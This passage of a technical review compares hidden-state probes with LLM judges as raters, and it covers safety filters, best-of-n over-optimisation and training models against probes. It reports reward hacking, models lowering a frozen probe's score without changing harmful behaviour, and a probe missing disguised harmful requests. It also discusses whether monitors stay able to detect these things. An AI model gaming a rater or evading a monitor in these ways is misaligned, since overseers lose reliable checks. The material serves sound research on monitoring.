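| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Fine-tuned | 50.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Frozen probe | 77.5 | 51.9 |
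| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Prompted | 58.2 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Frozen probe | 78.3 | 51.0 |

A probe on the smallest model did much better than prompting a model 13 times its size. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluating an answer takes less capacity than generating text, so small models can be good raters even when they write poor verdicts.

The probes had an advantage here too, because they were trained on DeepSeek-V3's scores, while the prompted models were given no examples of its scoring. The fine-tuned model was also trained on those scores, but its training seems to have failed. The researchers used equal numbers of answers for each of the five scores, so 60% of the answers counted as low quality, and a model that labels every answer low gets an F1 of about 45. The fine-tuned model was within half a point of that in 6 of the 15 combinations. There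 were often fewer than 100 training answers per score, which may have been too few for fine-tuning. Some test sets were also tiny, such as the 17 answers used to test fluency on one set of mathematics problems.

The probes did badly on new data. The researchers trained probes for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. Average F1 on the high-or-low task fell from 80.5 to 45.6, about the score for always answering "low". The researchers describe the transferred results as comparable to the original ones, but their figures don't support this.

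Mukherjee and Sitaram found no gain from hidden states when judges scored single answers against a rubric. They used two sets of 80 human scores for answers in Indian languages. They had predicted this result, reasoning that a judge that sees only one answer can't be swayed by differences in length or position between answers.

The null result is weak evidence, though, because the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human scores. Their correlations were −0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other, and the probes' were 0.017 and −0.053. Perhaps the judges understood too little of the answers, or the human scores were too noisy. If so, neither the hidden states nor the verdicts could have predicted the human scores, and the experiment would have found no gain whether or not the explanation about length was right.

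Other work has found gains for single answers without training a probe. A written score hides how sure the judge was. Suppose a judge gives the tokens "3", "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 for one answer, and 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 for another. It writes "4" both times, but the expected scores are 3.75 and 4.30:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,P(r)$$

The same calculation can use several layers by applying the output layer to each layer's hidden state and combining the results for the five score tokens. LAGER, published by Lai and colleagues in 2025, does this with a frozen model. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, it improved agreement with human scores on three ordinary English-language benchmarks.

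These findings are compatible, because reading the hidden states can help only if they contain information about the rating that the written score loses. Small models that follow scoring instructions poorly probably lose a lot, which would explain the large gains of Li, Zhang and colleagues.

### One evaluation, several output formats

If the loss happens at the output, the same judge should give inconsistent ratings when the required format changes. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

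The researchers traced which attention heads and per-token steps affected the answer in five models of 7 to 27 billion weights, using tasks such as judging grammar, sentence similarity and pairs of chatbot replies. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, affected the answer whether it was a number or a word. Other components near the final layer mattered for only one of the two formats. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models form a common evaluation, which separate output stages turn into a number or a word.

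To test this, they ran a model on a prompt that led it to give a rating of 5, and saved the output of the shared components. They then inserted those values while the model answered a yes/no question that it would normally answer "No". If the shared components carry the evaluation, the answer should change to "Yes".

In Qwen2.5-7B the answer changed at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks, and 66% of the time on the fifth. The other models were much less consistent. In Gemma-3-27B the answer changed in 97% of sentence-similarity cases but in no more than about 5% of cases on any other task. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed in at most 25% of cases on any task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to output stages that don't respond to a pattern from another format, since changing the hidden state along a single direction still changed the ratings. They acknowledge that the failures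 could also mean that part of the evaluation differs between formats in those models. The claim that the evaluation is shared across formats is therefore well supported for Qwen2.5-7B but tentative for the other models.

The single direction can also serve as a rater without being trained on human labels. On most combinations of model and task, its rank correlation with the correct ratings came within a few points of a supervised probe's. On the small set of chatbot preferences, it beat the written rating in four of the five models. But the expected score was better than the direction at predicting the star ratings of reviews. The expected score also needs only the token probabilities, so a developer can try it first.

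### Choosing between them

A trained rater is the better choice if the criterion is fixed and there are plenty of labels from the kind of data the rater will see. LoRA's results with 256 labels suggest that a few hundred may be enough, although that experiment trained judges to write verdicts instead of adding heads. If the criterion changes often or the answers come from many sources, a judge is easier to adapt and less likely to fail when the data changes. Developers who use a model through a service that returns only text can't read its hidden states, so a judge is their only choice.

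In most of the experiments above, the probe used the hidden states of a separate judge instead of the chatbot's own, which greatly reduces the compute it saves. The judge still has to process every answer, and it has to process each pair twice, once in each order. The probe saves only the compute needed to write the verdict, which is small unless the judge reasons first.

Some decisions, such as a refusal that a user may appeal, need a reason that a person can check. A head can't provide one, but a developer can have a judge write an explanation for just those cases. The explanation should still be verified, especially if the judge wrote it after the verdict.

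Developers can also combine hidden-state raters with judges that write their verdict. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a large judge to label the data for their probes, so the judge is needed only during training. Alternatively, a probe can pass its uncertain cases to a reasoning judge, much as Cunningham and colleagues' one-layer rater passed prompts to a fully retrained model. But the judge then can't correct the probe's confident errors. If the probe confidently rates the fluent reassurance about warfarin as safe, that answer won't reach the judge.

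## What happens when the score is used to filter, choose or train outputs?

Developers can use a rater's score to block bad outputs, to pick the best of several candidates, or to train a model to write outputs that score well. LaMDA's developers did all three. The KL measure used earlier for best-of-$n$ sampling shows how strongly each use shifts outputs towards what the rater scores highly. A filter that lets through a share $a$ of a chatbot's outputs gives a KL of $\log(1/a)$, or 0.001 if it blocks one output in a thousand. Picking the best of 100 candidates gives a KL of up to about 3.6, and training has no fixed upper limit.

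### Filtering when harm is rare

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges with a chatbot are harmful. A rater catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), $t$ the share of those that the rater catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

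$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The same rater's flags would be correct 90% of the time if 1% of exchanges were harmful, and 99.9% of the time if half were. In many test sets about half the exchanges are harmful, so the share of correct flags on them is a poor guide to the share a moderator will see.

The base rate also affects where to put the threshold. If an exchange has probability $p$ of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1 - p)\,c_f$, where $c_f$ is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$, where $c_m$ is the cost of a miss. Flagging is better when

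$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an exchange is $p$ = 1%. This only works if $p$ is accurate on real traffic. Suppose a rater was trained on data that was half harmful, and it gives an exchange a 99% probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one in 10,000 real exchanges is harmful, the correct odds are about 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%.

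Developers therefore often set thresholds from measured error rates instead. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts (weight 50) and the miss rate on attacks (weight 5). Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, this method can accept many false alarms for each attack caught when attacks are rare. In the example above, raising the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points flags 1,000 more harmless exchanges, and raising the miss rate by one percentage point lets through one more harmful exchange. Both changes raise the weighted average by the same amount, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

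### Screening in two stages

A rater that uses little compute can screen exchanges for a more accurate one. Suppose the first rater sends the second 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. Of the million exchanges, the second rater gets 99 harmful and about 50,000 harmless. If it flags 91% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, it produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms, the same as before.

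The expensive rater now processes only 5% of the traffic, so its false-alarm rate can be 2% instead of 0.1%. However, the harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones the first rater flagged as suspicious. If the two raters tend to make the same mistakes, the expensive one may not be able to achieve a 2% rate.

### Anthropic's production filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes Anthropic's two-stage filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous filter had one classifier for the user's input and another that received only the model's output. Some outputs look harmless without the question, such as "Yes, that's fine" when the reader doesn't know the question mentioned warfarin. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the conversation, which used 50% more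 compute.

They reduced the compute required in two steps. First, they put a small classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this arrangement uses $1/3 + 0.10 \approx 0.43$ units. Because the small classifier accounts for 77% of that, they then replaced it with a linear probe on Claude's own hidden states, which adds almost no compute. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the total with the small classifier.

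Training this probe raised a difficulty, because it has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it. The labels cover whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin with a perfectly harmless paragraph. An ordinary loss would push the score up on that paragraph too. The team averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time to get $\bar{z}_t$, then weighted the loss at each position by

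$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$, if one position scores −3 and another 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm expensive, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop the answer.

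The probe takes input from every layer of the model and did worse with fewer layers. The team trained it on soft labels from a larger fine-tuned classifier. It nearly matched the main classifier, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get round the safeguards, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the final score combines both raters:

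$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined score is −0.15. This is below a cut-off of 0, so the question gets an answer. Averaging helps most when the scores have different errors. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the main classifier's than those of another fine-tuned classifier did, probably because the probe uses a different model's hidden states.

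The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute (previous filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filter | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then main one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
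| Probe, then main classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and follows from the design. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from very few vulnerabilities. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and 13 in 695,000 on the previous filter. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions, their rewards and the model behind the filter also changed between tests.

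Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for a filter in earlier published work. Their own version of the previous filter refused only 0.073% of exchanges, so the improvement over that is much smaller. The final system also refused more than the cascade it replaced. It refused 500 exchanges per million, and the published figures don't show how many of those were harmful.

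### Google DeepMind's probes and very long prompts

A Gemini prompt can be about a million tokens long, for example a whole code repository with one harmful request in it. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested these probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows the weighted error over all their test sets, including short prompts and conversations.

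| Rater | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Highest token score, 20 directions | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Highest average over a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
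| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The first two probes failed because averaging dilutes a short attack. Taking the highest token score avoids this but lets any single token cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such score. The team's chosen probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest of these averages, so a single token has less effect.

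This probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted Gemini model. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a related probe outperforms all the prompted models, but in their results Flash and Pro do slightly better. The error bars are too wide to establish which is better.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a prompted model, Gemini Flash, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than Flash or the probe alone. The comparison somewhat favours the combined system, because the team plotted its results by trying many thresholds on the test data, and most of the differences are within the error bars. Unlike this system, Anthropic's design involves the second classifier in every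 decision to flag, so it can overrule a confident false alarm.

A second stage matters for a probe like this because the probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, which would be 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts. It also missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues leave rating Gemini's answers to future work.

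### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-$n$ sampling, an answer can win because it is good or because the rater overrates it, and the winner is usually a bit of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of this. Let the score $S$ be the true quality $Q$ plus an independent error $E$, where both are normally distributed with mean 0. Then

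$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is error. The best of 10 answers then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. With 100 answers, the averages are 3.5 and 1.8. As the number of answers grows, the score overstates quality by more, but quality keeps rising.

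Quality falls only if the rater's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the rater is perfect except that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that always earns the highest score. Ordinary answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and flawed answers have a quality of −3.

| Number of answers | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average quality of the winner |
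|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

As the number of sampled answers $n$ grows, ordinary quality improves slowly, while the chance that at least one answer is flawed rises almost in proportion to $n$ at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can only return something the model already writes, so the danger depends on how common the flaw is and on $n$.

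A rater can also have this problem even if no single flaw causes it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. When a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one, the rater scores the correct answer higher 67% of the time. But 2.3% of incorrect answers score above 4, compared with 0.13% of correct ones. If both kinds are equally common, an answer scoring above 4 is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as right, which can't be inferred from the accuracy on pairs alone.

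### The scaling results of 2022 and later tests

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a reward model in place of human judges, as Yang, Ding and colleagues later did to test GRM. This model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion weights and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of those labels. They then used the smaller models to select outputs or to train the model that produced them, and scored the results with the 6-billion-weight model.

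With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{training}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the rater. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 answers per prompt. The team chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit to the original data alone.

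Larger raters and more labels raised the quality that selection or training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, raters of every size were barely better than chance. Making the writing model larger had little effect on where quality peaked. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve quality at a given KL, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

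The models were GPT-3 models, which are small or old by current standards, so the specific numbers are out of date, but the general pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop quality from falling. This is consistent with the later finding by Lamparth and colleagues that suppressing one bias can shift the problem to another trait.

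*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as $n$ increases, depending on the rater. A developer can find out which pattern applies only by checking quality separately at several values of $n$.

Another remedy is to sample from the answers, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top one. Soft best-of-$n$ picks each answer with a probability that grows with its score $r$, typically in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ favours high scores more strongly. With $\beta = 2$, answers that score 5.0, 4.8 and 3.0 have chances of about 59%, 40% and 1%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice.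 Moderate values of $\beta$ did better than always taking the top candidate, but the gain was modest and no single value was best throughout.

The same effect occurs when developers choose between raters. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to write and test about 2,500 probe designs, keeping those that scored best on validation data. The selected designs improved less on the test data than their validation scores suggested, partly because some had happened to start from favourable random weights.

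### When the writing model changes

Training a model on a rater's scores moves its outputs away from the data the rater learned from. The gap can keep widening because each round of training starts from the changed model.

Another problem with using a probe on the writing model's own hidden states is that training the model changes the hidden states it produces for the same text, so an unchanged probe can give that text a different score. A separate reward model gives the same text the same score until someone retrains it.

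One response is to update the reward model along with the model being trained. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a reward model that also takes in the hidden states of the model being trained. A small attention module picks out information from that model's last layer and mixes it into the vector that the reward head uses. The mixture starts with only the reward model's own vector and gradually gives more weight to the new information. After each training step, the researchers update the attention module and the reward head, but keep the reward model's own language model frozen.

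They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot in this way and compared its answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. The figures are win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% |
| Ordinary, with its head updated | 31.0% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% |
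| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

Using the hidden states made results worse when the reward model had not learned to use them, but when it had, they improved results by 3.5 points more than updating the head alone. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of human-style preferences also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

This result is promising, but it doesn't show that R2M solves over-optimisation. R2M makes its new training pairs from its own scores, marking the highest-scoring answer in each group as better than the lowest. If the reward model overrates fluent reassurance, these pairs will teach it to keep doing so. The accuracy test also used existing answers rather than those the chatbot had learned to write by the end of training. Huang and colleagues point out that R2M gives higher rewards during training, but part of its loss pushes the scores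 in each group apart, so higher rewards are weak evidence of better answers. A more direct test would be to have people rate the chatbot's answers at several points in training and compare their ratings with R2M's scores.

### Estimating the expected reward

The writing model's hidden states can also help in training by estimating a baseline for the reward. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline $b$ from each reward $R$, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats the model's normal result on that prompt. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, a correct answer scores $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and a wrong one scores $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$. A good baseline makes training less noisy, but estimating one normally requires many answers to each prompt or a second large model.

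In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) instead used a linear probe. Their method, POISE, uses it to predict the expected reward from the model's hidden states and its uncertainty about each token. The reward comes from a program that checks the answer.

The probe's errors do much less damage here than they would in a reward. If the baseline doesn't depend on the answer $y$ that it is compared with, its average effect on the direction of training is

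$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[b\,\nabla \log P(y)\right] = b\,\nabla \sum_y P(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A bad baseline adds noise, but it doesn't reward the model for fooling the probe. To keep each baseline independent of the answer it applied to, the team had the model write two answers to each prompt and set each answer's baseline from the other's hidden states. When they used an answer's own hidden states instead, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

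POISE averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 56.8 for a strong existing method that uses eight answers per prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE scored 49.9 and the existing method scored 48.0.

The probe stayed about as accurate throughout training even though the model kept changing, which is the more relevant finding for raters. Choi and colleagues refitted the probe at every step, using recent answers whose rewards they knew. This gave POISE a steady supply of new, independent labels, which R2M lacked. Such labels are easy to get when a program can check the answer. For a criterion like "gives no dangerous advice", somebody would have to keep labelling new answers. Choi and colleagues leave such graded or noisier rewards to future work.

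### Training against a probe

Training a model directly to lower a probe's score on its own hidden states applies the strongest pressure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with the probe as the only guide to good behaviour. For harmfulness, the researchers used an 8-billion-weight Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. For honesty, they used a 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

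They first trained probes on labelled answers, 750 harmful and 750 harmless in the harmfulness experiments. At each step the model wrote new answers, the probe gave every token a score $z$, and LoRA training reduced

$$L_{\text{probe}} = \text{average of } \max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

This loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower, well on the "harmless" side. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

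With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.40. The researchers found that training had moved the hidden states of both harmful and harmless answers along the probe's direction until both were on the harmless side.

Training a model to lower a probe's score can bring the loss to zero without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the probe scores harmful answers 2 and harmless ones −2, and the loss on a harmful answer is 3. If training moves every hidden state so that all scores fall by 3, harmful answers score −1 and harmless ones −5. The loss is now zero, but the two kinds of answer are as far apart as before. A probe refitted to the new hidden states would put its boundary halfway between them, at −3 on the old scale. The scores would return to 2 and −2, and the loss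 on harmful answers would return to 3.

The researchers therefore tried refitting the probe after every step, either starting from its current weights or training it again from scratch. Neither version needed new labels, because the researchers ran the same labelled texts through the changed model to get up-to-date hidden states. Both versions greatly reduced harmful answers, while the models kept at least 95% of their performance on ordinary tests. The probe's direction ended up as much as 90 degrees from where it started.

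The answers that replaced the harmful ones weren't always good. At the chosen stopping points, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses. The models often treated a dangerous request as if it were about something innocent, or gave an answer with no usable content. Many responses were broken text, especially from Mistral. The probe penalises harmful content but doesn't specify a good answer, so the model can avoid the penalty by producing nonsense.

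The honesty results are more encouraging. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, and to 0.75 with several linear probes together. The answers stayed coherent, and typically corrected a false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed.

### Can new probes still detect the behaviour?

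Some researchers worry that training against a probe will teach a model to hide what the probe measures, leaving developers no way to check it. To test this, the study trained new linear probes on the finished models. The table gives AUROC at the best layer for models trained against continuously updated probes.

| Model and property | Before training | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 nonlinear probes |
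|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes could still detect both properties almost as well as before. The same was true for harmfulness after training against frozen probes. So updating the probe mattered for changing the model's behaviour, but a new probe could detect harm either way. A developer relying on the old frozen probe would have seen a perfect score and concluded that the problem was gone.

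Most of this evidence concerns texts the trained models did not write. The main test used answers from existing datasets, and another used answers from the models before training. The results show that the trained models still represent harm differently from harmlessness when they process these texts. The results don't directly show that a new probe would catch the harmful answers a trained model still produces, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

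Detection was also weak on an important test, which measured honesty under pressure. Training reduced detection only slightly there, but new probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks used to test the finished models were not designed to evade this kind of training. A larger model trained for thousands of steps might find ways to lower the score that these models did not, and the researchers leave stronger optimisation as an open question. One precaution would be to label a sample of the trained model's own answers at intervals and fit a separate probe to them that is never used in training.
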